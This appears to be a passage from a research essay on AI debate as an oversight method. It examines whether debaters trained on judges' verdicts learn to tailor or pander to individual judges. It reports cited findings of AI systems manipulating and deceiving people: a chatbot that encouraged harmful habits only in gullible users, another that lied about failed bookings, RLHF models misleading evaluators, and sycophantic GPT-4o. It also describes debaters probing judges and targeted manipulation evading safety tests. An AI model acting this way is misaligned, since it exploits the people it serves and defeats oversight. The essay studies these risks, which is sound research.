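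If the true effects do differ, the most likely reason is that the untailored arguments differed in strength. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences in each stage of the Salvi debates, which left no room for the dense facts that worked so well in the British trial. A persuader with two sentences has to choose one reason, and knowing the listener should help most with that choice.

Newer experiments show how much length matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems prompted to provide information moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write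 about 51 words per reply at human speed, its advantage over the same debaters, who had since received extra coaching, fell to zero.

Debates between AI systems usually have tight length limits too. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words, and Google DeepMind capped critiques at 150. These debates are closer in length to the Salvi debates than to the long conversations in which facts persuaded much better than personalization. Personalization might therefore have a larger effect in a debate than 0.43 points, but nobody has tested this by varying length and personalization together.

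What the persuader knows about a person also matters, and facts about the person's identity may be the least useful kind. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. The 2,193 participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and the AI then answered those reasons. A single tailored message worked about as well as a whole dialogue, and halving the length of the AI's replies only slightly reduced the effect. Of the changes tested, only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments reduced the effect substantially.

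That is tailoring, and mostly accommodation. The experiment shows that facts are necessary, but it can't show how much the tailoring added, because every version of the treatment responded to the person's own theory and none offered a stock rebuttal to everyone who believed the same thing.

The participants in these trials also had a different role from a judge. In the Salvi debates, people argued an assigned side themselves, and in most conditions their opinions shifted toward it. A judge has no side to defend, so they may be easier to sway. But a judge who expects both speakers to try to persuade them may be harder to sway than a person chatting with an AI.

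### From attitude points to verdicts

A shift of 0.43 points changes a verdict only if it moves the judge across the midpoint. A shift that small can change the verdict of a nearly undecided judge but not of a committed one, so it doesn't mean that a debater wins 0.43% more debates.

The first of the 2026 experiments gives a rough way to estimate how many people change sides for a given average shift in opinion. The AI moved people 4.6 to 8.2 points further than the various groups of human persuaders did. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, an average difference of 16.5 percentage points. This works out to two to four more converts per hundred opponents for each extra point of average shift. At that rate, a shift of 0.43 points would convert about one more opponent in a hundred.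 The true figure is probably lower, because opponents had more room to move than the average participant.

In the running example, then, the tailored appeal would win about 61% of debates rather than 80%, compared with 60% for the evidence on safeguards. An experimenter would need about 37,500 debates of each kind to detect that difference with reasonable confidence.

A developer can't dismiss a one-point advantage, though. Training on verdicts makes winning arguments more probable, and it can include far more debates than a trial, especially when the judge is a language model, so a small but consistent advantage can add up over many updates. Training can also teach a debater when tailoring helps more. The 0.43 points is an average across the issues and people in the trial, including cases where the personal data were useless. A debater that tailors only when it is confident, and only on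 questions such as assisted dying where faith matters a lot, could gain more than the average and avoid the penalty for guessing wrong.

The British trial offers some evidence against this. Its reward models repeatedly selected replies for persuasiveness, sometimes with access to personal data, yet personalization never added more than a point. Selection itself added 2.32 points for the open-source models, whose replies came to contain more checkable claims and a larger share of false ones. When a persuader has room to make many claims, selection seems to produce that tactic before it produces tailoring.

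However, the reward model could only choose among replies that an existing model had generated, while reinforcement learning can gradually produce arguments that the original model would hardly ever have written. Tailoring may also be the main advantage left once every debater has learned to use as many facts as the word limit allows.

### Persuaders that model their audience

Researchers have built persuaders with an explicit judge model, usually under the name of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, describe the one closest to a debater trained on verdicts. It is a small model with 3 billion parameters that tries to win over another language model in conversation. Before each turn:

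1. The persuader lists claims that someone might raise against its position.
2. A separate predictor reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each of those claims.
3. The persuader receives the list and the estimates, reasons about them, and writes its next argument.

The training reward is the increase in the listener's agreement that the argument produces, divided by the largest increase possible. If agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, the increase is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the reward is 0.25.

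The team also trained the same persuader without the listener model, which provides the comparison needed for premise 3. The results below are for the version built on Qwen2.5 and show average shifts in agreement, in percentage points, across three sets of topics. The persuader trained only against the Qwen listener.

| Listener | Untrained | Trained without listener model | Trained with listener model |
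|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The listener model produced a gain of 4.5 points with the familiar listener and a loss of 1.6 points with Llama. It produced a gain of 5.8 points with Phi-4, but that only restored what ordinary training had lost, since the untrained persuader had done nearly as well. The average gain across all three listeners was 2.9 points, and it was 2.6 points for a second persuader built on Llama 3.2.

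These gains are several times larger than any that personalization achieved with people. Language models may be easier to predict or persuade than people are. The persuader also modeled what the listener thought about particular objections, which it could use directly in its next argument. If it had known only the listener's party, it would have had to guess those views. Debates with LLM judges could therefore reward tailoring more than the human trials suggest, provided the debater gets some reaction from the judge during the debate.

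The planning system in *ARGUS*, mentioned earlier for its results with a simulated skeptic, infers its audience from the topic or post alone. It lists the positions the audience probably holds and the motives behind them, then the audience's values and ways to reconcile the argument with those values. In an outline, it gives each point a purpose, such as supplying evidence or appealing to emotion.

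In most head-to-head comparisons, a language model acting as judge preferred arguments from a system that models its audience. The system's advantage was less consistent on separate 0-to-5 ratings of persuasiveness. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, it scored 4.11 on ChangeMyView posts, against 3.82 for a simpler method that plans and then writes, but it scored slightly below that method on the other two sets of topics. The system also searches the web and revises its drafts, so the head-to-head wins don't show how much modeling the audience helps.

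A persuader may not need to model its listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), as its title suggests, distinguishes persuading people from being able to plan around what they know and want. The experimenters assigned human listeners preferences, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and showed them only part of the information about proposals on language models. A persuader could choose which facts to reveal by working out what a listener wanted and didn't yet know. If models persuade well without doing that, a debater's success with a religious judge isn't evidence that it identified the judge's religion.

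### What an opponent changes

In a debate, an opponent can answer the tailored argument. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. This looks much larger than any effect in the personalization trials because it is already measured in verdicts. It should be discounted somewhat, since Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six LLM judges and moved none of them the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of pretested manipulations, though training would select arguments in a similar way, by keeping what works. None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own, but all four estimates favored the manipulated side.

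The researchers also left out biases that are hard to trigger through text alone, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Pandering would exploit this bias. The opponent also never answered the manipulation, so the 8.6 points is closer to the effect of a tactic that the opponent fails to notice.

An opponent that notices the tactic could tell the judge about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them about a policy reduced its effect by 6.83 points. They also made more mental counterarguments and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. But when Costello and colleagues told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, it persuaded them about as well as it did without the warning. Warnings may weaken appeals more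 than they weaken facts that answer the listener's own reasons. That would be convenient, because warnings would then hurt pandering more than accommodation, but two experiments on different subjects aren't enough to establish it.

Judges in a debate already know that both sides want to win, so this general warning would add little. The opponent would have to expose the specific tactic. The headset experiment comes closest to testing that, and its result is less reassuring. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, the adaptive chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, but participants' opinions showed no clear sign of moving less. This is only a hint that people may resent a tactic and still be swayed by it, because the experiment had 24 participants and the disclosure always came halfway through.

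An opponent can also help by supplying what the other side left out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judge factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after this help.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
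|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved mainstream judges and skeptics equally, by about 7 points. According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for skeptics, but those figures are debate's lead over consultancy. The leads differ because a lone consultant made mainstream judges worse and skeptics somewhat better. Debate's lead among skeptics was not statistically significant.

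The harm from a lone advisor is the more important result. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of skeptics. The same kind of one-sided case therefore had quite different effects on people with different beliefs, which is another example of premise 1. Overall, 22.9% of consultancy sessions with mainstream judges turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

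The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues support the same conclusion. Debate made people more accurate, while a single consultant left their accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). On a related claim that was not debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A debate may therefore correct one belief without much changing the outlook behind it.

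In these experiments the opponent could appeal to a fact. In a debate on assisted dying, facts would help against some tailored arguments. If a debater tells a Catholic judge that the Church's teaching on compassion supports a permissive law, the opponent can point out that the Church rejects assisted dying, and the evidence suggests that judges often respond to such corrections. Facts would help less against a debater who makes only true statements about compassion and doesn't mention safeguards. The opponent could point out the omission, but a judge moved by the appeal would have no false claim to reject. The opponent's most effective reply might be to appeal to another Catholic teaching, such as the sanctity of life, and then both debaters would be tailoring their arguments.

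## Debates in which the judge asks questions

The judge in a static debate reads a finished transcript and gives a verdict, while the judge in an interactive debate can also write to the debaters between rounds. Questions let the judge clear up a misunderstanding before it affects the verdict, but they also show both debaters what the judge believes. This is hard to avoid, because a question precise enough to get a useful answer usually reveals why the judge is asking.

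### Three questions about assisted dying

Suppose again that half the pool of judges is religious and half is secular, and that the debaters know nothing else about their judge. The judge writes one question after each of three rounds.

After the opening statements in a debate about legalizing assisted dying, the judge asks, "Isn't this what already happens when a doctor gives someone a lot of morphine?" The judge has confused assisted dying with pain relief, which might have gone unnoticed in a static debate. Religious and secular judges are about equally likely to make this mistake, so the question doesn't reveal the judge's faith, but it does show both debaters a gap in the judge's knowledge. Either debater could explain the difference or exploit the confusion. The debater for permission could argue that the law would only regulate what doctors do anyway, and the debater against could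 suggest that morphine makes the law unnecessary. A debater who exploits the confusion risks being corrected by the other.

After the next round, the judge writes, "My aunt's last month was hard, but it brought the family back together. Would anyone tell a patient that this can happen?" A debater could answer this reasonable question about safeguards by describing the counseling that the law requires, but the question also shows that the judge has watched a relative die and valued the time. If religious judges are twice as likely as secular ones to write this, the probability that the judge is religious rises from 50% to 67%. The debater for permission now has a reason to argue that the law would let some patients live longer, and the debater against it has a reason to drop its statistics and describe a reconciliation at a deathbed.

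Finally, the judge asks only the debater arguing for permission, "What would you tell people who think a life isn't ours to end?" If religious judges are four times as likely as other judges to ask this, the probability that the judge is religious rises to 89%. With the invented win rates from earlier, the appeal to compassion as the judge's faith teaches it would win about 74% of debates, compared with 60% for the evidence on safeguards. The debater arguing against permission hardly needs an argument, since it can repeat the judge's phrase. The judge has also shown which side they doubt by questioning only that side.

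The judge did ask for an answer to a religious objection, though, so answering it is not necessarily pandering. The debater could reason from conjecture, as Rawls described, and explain how people who hold the objection's premise have reached different conclusions. About one in nine judges who asked these questions would be secular people testing the argument, and an appeal to faith would probably lose with them.

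### Experiments with judges who ask questions

In an early test, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people act as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, and could show the judge short verified quotations. The judge began by stating how probable each answer seemed. Between rounds, the judge wrote comments or questions and updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge chose when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round.

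A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. For example, a probability of 50% scored −1 and 80% scored −0.32. The debaters could therefore see after every speech how close they were to winning.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference that was not significant.

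Michael and colleagues note that letting judges speak helps debaters understand the judges' beliefs and makes consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline. In consultancy, the judge's questions are the only check on the consultant. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

The researchers describe the debaters' better understanding of the judge as an advantage, and in their experiment it probably was. The judges knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of debates they started with probabilities between 45% and 55%, so they had few opinions for a debater to exploit. Yet in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict (only about seven debates), the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's. It is unclear whether the debaters learned of the intuition from the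 judge's comments or shared it themselves.

Debaters may need to know something about the judge to say anything useful on value questions. Michael and colleagues discuss a debate system that answers users' questions, where the right reading of an ambiguous question depends on the user's situation, values and goals. Debaters would have to get these from a profile, infer them, or ask. The researchers suggest letting debaters question the judge before committing to an answer, but warn that debaters could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's interests.

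Khan and colleagues tested whether a judge's questions improve verdicts in debates about similar stories. In their interactive debates, a human judge could write to both debaters after each round, while in their static debates the judge only read. Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer debates toward whatever they were unsure about. Their analysis of errors suggests one reason. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its evidence badly, while it had ignored a concern the judge raised in only 5%.

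On 400 questions, every LLM judge was less accurate after interactive debates than after static ones. In consultancy, however, the judges became more accurate with more rounds, possibly because asking questions made them less deferential to the consultant. A judge's questions therefore seem to help most when there is no opponent to raise the same doubts, at least when the topic is facts in a story.

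Khan and colleagues also found signs that judges' comments reveal their verdicts. When they used the earlier human debates to train an LLM judge, they removed the human judge's last comment, because people often wrote comments like "I'm leaning towards A". LLM judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after interactive debates, probably because the LLMs could read the human judge's comments. A debater could use the same comments to tell which way a judge is leaning.

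Researchers have published few interactive debates since. Rahman and colleagues let their mainstream and skeptical judges question either GPT-4o debater during three rounds about COVID-19 claims. They had no static debates for comparison, so we can't tell from the two groups' equal gains what the questions contributed. They also had two language models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Debaters cited conflicting evidence for 67% of claims with both groups of judges, and they used the other main strategies at rates that differed between the groups by no more than four points. They rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to empathy.

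A skeptic's questions presumably revealed the skepticism, yet GPT-4o argued in much the same way as it did with other judges. This is mildly reassuring, although such broad labels can't show whether it chose different evidence for skeptics. In a related test, LLM judges played people from the study, and their accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's background and beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. In both tests, the debaters argued about factual claims and had sources to cite.

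In the newest study with human judges, Carro and colleagues (2026) used static debates and let judges ask questions only in consultancy. Nobody seems to have compared static and interactive debates on a moral question, where the judge's questions would reveal the most about the judge.

### Leaks and probes

Judges can reveal their beliefs unprompted, which is passive leakage. In active probing, a debater makes a statement to see how the judge reacts. In the running example, the debater for permission might mention in passing that some families find meaning in the final weeks, then see whether the judge takes up the point.

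Language models can tailor their arguments to what a listener reveals incidentally. In one dialogue from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion tailored to the listener, the listener complained that protests block traffic and bother friends. The model inferred that practical arguments would work better than abstract principles, and it changed the listener's view by describing what protests achieve. This dialogue comes from a selection of successful cases, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

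A judge's questions can reveal how the judge will vote. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) found that almost all US justices asked more questions of the side they later voted against, and that those questions tended to be longer. An observer could therefore often guess a justice's vote just by counting questions. But Justices Kennedy and O'Connor, who were known for casting deciding votes, questioned the two sides almost alike.

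The evidence on AI persuaders probing their listeners is mixed. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, persuaders tried to win a listener over to one policy proposal. Sometimes they could see what the listener knew and valued, and sometimes they had to find out. When OpenAI's o3 played against people who acted on their own preferences, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.6 times per game. It succeeded in 43% of the 23 games where it had to find out and 94% of the 18 where it was given the information. These samples are small, and the difference was no longer significant when fewer games were excluded.

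When o3 tried to persuade a computer program that revealed its preferences only when asked, it asked roughly 4.7 times per game but won only 6% of games. It won 65% when it could see the preferences. Human persuaders won 29% when they had to ask and 22% when they could see the preferences. So o3 was much better at using information about a listener than at obtaining it. In an interactive debate, the judge's own questions would supply some of that information.

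However, o3 dates from April 2025, and its developers did not train it for this task. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model to persuade a language model that played reluctant people, such as patients or employees. The trained persuader asked about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, and later mostly offered specific plans and asked for a commitment. It won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also began with questions but without this training.

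This experiment shows that a model can learn to combine questions with persuasion when it is rewarded for doing so, but not that training on verdicts would make a debater start probing the judge. The researchers gave each listener one of four hidden kinds of resistance, such as a threatened identity or a dislike of pressure. Each kind called for a different approach, so identifying it was bound to help. Even before any training, the small model also tended to ask more questions early in the conversation.

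Debaters have less reason to probe the judge than these persuaders did. Debates usually have tight word limits, so a probe takes up space that an argument could fill. The opponent also sees the judge's reaction and gets the same information without using any words. A consultant has no opponent, so it alone benefits from what a probe reveals. It is unknown whether trained debaters would probe anyway.

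If debaters can see the judge's probabilities after each round, though, every argument also tests what persuades the judge, whether or not the debater intends it to. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people who reported their beliefs at every turn. The reports revealed differences in how people responded to rhetorical strategies, which ratings taken only before and after the conversation would have hidden. A debater that saw such reports could learn which of its appeals had worked on its judge, though only from two or three observations.

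### Ways to ask without revealing as much

Four changes to the format would limit what debaters learn from a judge's questions.

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses | What debaters can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed before the debate | Answers to predictable doubts | Follow-up questions | Nothing about this judge, if all judges use the same list |
| A neutral intermediary rewords the questions | Follow-up questions | Some of the judge's meaning | What the judge asks about, and whom |
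| One person asks and another decides | Follow-up questions in natural wording | The decider's chance to clear up their own confusion | The outlook of the person asking |
| Verdict estimates hidden until the end | All questions | The debaters' knowledge of what is still in doubt | Whatever the questions reveal |

Fixed questions work only if every judge uses the same list. If judges wrote their own, the debaters would learn about the judge before making their opening statements. A common list also prevents debaters from steering the questioning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a model's answers can influence what a person asks next, which complicates any guarantee about the outcome. A common list might include a question about the difference between assisted dying and pain relief, but it would not address confusion caused by something a debater said.

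An intermediary could reword the question about the judge's aunt as "What would doctors tell a patient who is undecided?", which removes the family story but keeps the point. It could also send every question to both debaters, to hide which side the judge doubts. Rewording would help little with the question about whether a life is ours to end, because that question is about the same belief it reveals. Judges would also have to trust the intermediary not to slant their questions.

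Khan and colleagues separated the questioner from the judge, but only in consultancy. In their static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a human gave the verdict. They found no significant differences between their static and interactive formats, so the human judges apparently lost little by not asking their own questions. But a person deciding about assisted dying may have doubts that nobody else would think to raise.

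This separation is still the most promising of the four, because it allows follow-up questions and removes much of the reward for tailoring. Suppose the developer draws both people at random from the pool in the running example. Even if the debater is certain the asker is religious, the decider is no less likely to be secular. The debater would then do better with the evidence on safeguards, as it would with a judge it knew nothing about. The developer would need to remove comments such as "I'm leaning towards A" from the transcript, or the decider might follow the asker.

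Hiding the verdict estimates from debaters sacrifices the least, since researchers can still collect them. But hiding them during a debate isn't enough if the developer also uses them in training. In the experiment by Liu, Shen and colleagues, the persuader never saw how the listener's beliefs changed during the conversation. The researchers measured the changes after each turn and added them to the training reward, which raised the rate of full agreement from 35.8% to 52.5%. Michael and colleagues suggest a similar turn-by-turn reward for training debaters, based on predictions of the final verdict. It would probably make training more efficient, but it would also teach debaters more quickly which arguments persuade their judges.

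## How training teaches a model the quirks of its labelers

Training on verdicts teaches a debater the judges' tastes, even if it never probes the judges or learns who they are. Premise 4 of the worry is that such training strengthens tailoring. Researchers call the people or models that supply feedback like these verdicts labelers or annotators, and a debate judge is a labeler who picks a winner.

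Labelers' feedback can change a model in three ways. The model may exploit a bias that all the labelers share. It may pick up one labeler's quirk and repeat it to everyone. Or it may learn a conditional policy, behaving differently depending on a cue about who is labeling. Only the conditional policy is tailoring, but a developer who sees a debater quote scripture in a debate about assisted dying can't tell from that alone which of the three produced it.

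### One labeler for the ethics questions

Suppose a developer collects verdicts on 600 debates, 200 about ethics and 400 about history, from three labelers. One of them, Ruth, is devout. She once taught ethics, so the developer sends her most of the ethics debates. The last two columns show how often each labeler picks a speech with the given feature over an equally good speech without it. All the numbers are invented.

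| Labeler | Ethics debates | History debates | Picks the speech with statistics | Picks the speech citing scripture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 180 | 40 | 60% | 80% |
| Ben | 10 | 180 | 60% | 40% |
| Chloe | 10 | 180 | 60% | 40% |

All three labelers are a little too impressed by statistics, so a debater trained on their verdicts will add numbers to every speech, relevant or not. Comparing the labelers with one another won't reveal this bias, because they all share it.

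Ruth strongly prefers arguments that cite scripture, and the other two labelers dislike them less strongly. If the debater adopts a single style for all debates, citing scripture wins (220 × 0.8 + 380 × 0.4) ÷ 600 = 54.7% of the time, because Ruth's preference outweighs the others' dislike. That is more than half, so training rewards it. The debater absorbs this quirk and begins citing scripture even in debates about the causes of the First World War, where doing so loses more often than it wins.

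But the debater can see what each debate is about. Citing scripture wins 76% of ethics debates, where Ruth gives 90% of the verdicts, and 44% of history debates. The debater does best by citing scripture only in ethics debates, which raises its overall win rate to 58.7%. If it always knew who was judging and cited scripture only to Ruth, it would win 61%. Knowing the topic therefore gives the debater nearly four-fifths of the possible gain, even if the developer hides Ruth's name.

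If the developer then uses the debater with other judges, it will keep citing scripture in ethics debates and will lose 60% of those judged by Ben or Chloe. Ruth judged nearly all the ethics debates during training, so the debater learned to cite scripture whenever the question was about ethics, without learning to recognize Ruth.

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices and then train the main model on its scores. In a common version, if one speech scores *s* points more than another, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*). A 76% preference corresponds to 1.15 points and a 44% preference to −0.24. A reward model that fits the 600 verdicts well will therefore add about 1.15 points for scripture in ethics debates and subtract about 0.24 in history debates. In its scores,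 Ruth's taste now looks like a general preference on ethics.

Reward models don't seem to reflect this kind of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that they scored two responses about as far apart when labelers disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every labeler's choice. Pooling labelers' choices can also produce a preference that no labeler holds. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two people who like coffee at different temperatures and pools their choices without recording who made them. A model that assumes a single taster matches neither person.

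### The marks labelers leave in data

Data sets often depend on a few prolific workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three data sets that paid workers wrote questions or sentences for. In one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. When the researchers gave BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the identity of each question's writer, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also identify the most prolific writer from the text alone, with an F1 score of 0.8.

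The same model was up to 23 points less accurate on questions by workers who were absent from its training data than on a random selection of questions. To check whether those questions were just harder, Geva and colleagues moved a few of a prolific worker's questions into the training set. In OpenBookQA and one other data set, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity with the writer explained much of the drop. The effects were marginal in the largest data set, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 workers.

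These workers wrote the material, while a judge may only name a winner, which reveals much less. Judges who explain their verdicts reveal more. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined four annotators who each decided whether one sentence followed from another and wrote a short explanation. A classifier identified the annotator from one explanation 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A debater would rarely see 50 explanations from one judge at once, but a training run with a small judge pool could easily contain thousands.

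Many public data sets omit the labelers' identities, so outsiders can seldom check whether someone like Ruth dominates the ethics questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) addressed this in HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses, by using each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. Scores in three positions were higher and less varied than in the others, and two positions had wider gaps between the scores of paired responses. Because the positions are not people, these patterns only hint at what the real identities would show.

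The choice of labelers can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labelers from two RLHF data sets. The majority view on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that people often answer questions about values without holding a settled opinion, so some of what a model learns from them is not a preference.

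Developers also create shared biases when they screen labelers. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Khan and colleagues similarly started their debate experiments with 30 human judges and kept 21, partly based on how well the judges agreed with one another. This is sensible when a question about a story has one right answer. In debates about assisted dying, the same screen would remove people whose values differ from the majority's, and the debaters would then train to appeal to whatever the remaining judges have in common.

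### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

The clearest demonstration of a conditional policy comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, such as gambling or smoking, and wanted permission to continue.

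1. The chatbot replied to a new batch of users.
2. A second language model, playing the users, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.
4. It adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make the good examples more probable and the bad ones less so.

The experiment included "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit, and users who preferred sound advice. Before replying, the chatbot saw a short profile of the user, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged the habit in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

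The selection step probably explains how so few users could influence the chatbot. At 2%, about three in every 160 conversations involve a gameable user, and the program keeps the ten best-rated as good examples. If gameable users rate encouragement very highly, their conversations will make up far more than 2% of the good examples. An encouraging reply to anyone else gets a low rating and may become a bad example. No single style of reply pleases both groups, so the chatbot gets the highest ratings by using each user's profile to decide how to reply.

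The cue can be meaningless. In follow-up experiments in which half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the hints about character with a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the original profiles, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it cautious. This supports the worry about Ruth, since a debater needs no insight into a labeler if the topic of the debate happens to correlate with who the labeler is.

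A chatbot can also identify gameable users through conversation. In another variant, gameable and ordinary users sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking with them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. When the opening messages contained only faint hints, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so easily after two. An interactive debate would give a debater the same opportunity to learn about its judge.

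Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem, giving the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users the same scores as before training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made chatbots look better on the tests. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training had mixed success. In a booking task, a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying once the veto was in place, but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

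Williams and colleagues found the general effect, harmful behavior after training on user ratings, in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Nobody else seems to have repeated the 2% experiment, and all of its users were simulated. The closest evidence from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers, though the models did not single out particular evaluators.

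The paper also contains a good argument against premise 4. A model usually knows nothing about the paid labeler who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on the whole group on average. The paper's exception is labelers who converse with the model. Ruth's case is a second exception, because the developer assigned topics unevenly. The argument holds if a static debate's judge is drawn at random from the pool. Training should then produce shared biases and absorbed quirks but not much tailoring to individuals.

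### The GPT-4o episode

Training on feedback from many real users can make a model more sycophantic, as seems to have happened with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

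Tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Since users' approval had also helped train the model, their approval in the trial was weak evidence that it was behaving well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage and released it. It began the rollback three days later, on April 28. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

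This looks mainly like a bias that many users share, which the model then applied to everyone. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, which is a slight sign that the model also adapted to individual users, but it had no evidence that memory had this effect broadly.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained on real users' reactions. Messages with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" had often received a "Love Reaction", and the share of the chatbot's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version, which sometimes repeated the word over and over. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that feedback from only a few users can change what a model tells all users. Real systems learned these quirks, which suggests that a minority of a debater's judges could also affect its speeches to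 the rest.

### Selecting arguments that a judge model likes

Most debate experiments have not trained the debaters. Khan and colleagues optimized their debaters for persuasiveness by selecting among the models' drafts, without changing the models' parameters.

1. The debater wrote several versions of its argument, up to 16 in the main experiments.
2. A preference model, GPT-4-Turbo with a prompt to predict what the judge would find persuasive, scored each one. Like the judge, it could not read the story.
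3. The debater used the version with the highest score.

For some debaters, another model also wrote critiques of the draft. The debater revised its argument in response to the most useful critique, but this helped less than selection.

Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts applies only mild pressure. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. Selection also leaves the model unchanged, so its effects don't accumulate across debates. Reinforcement learning shifts the whole curve, and each round of training builds on the last.

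Under this mild pressure, GPT-4-Turbo judged with 76% accuracy after debates, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Stronger debaters also made other LLM judges more accurate, including ones from a different company than the preference model, so selection had not just found arguments that appealed to GPT-4-Turbo. For consultants, however, selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, perhaps because the models already argued well for the truth and had more room to improve at misleading.

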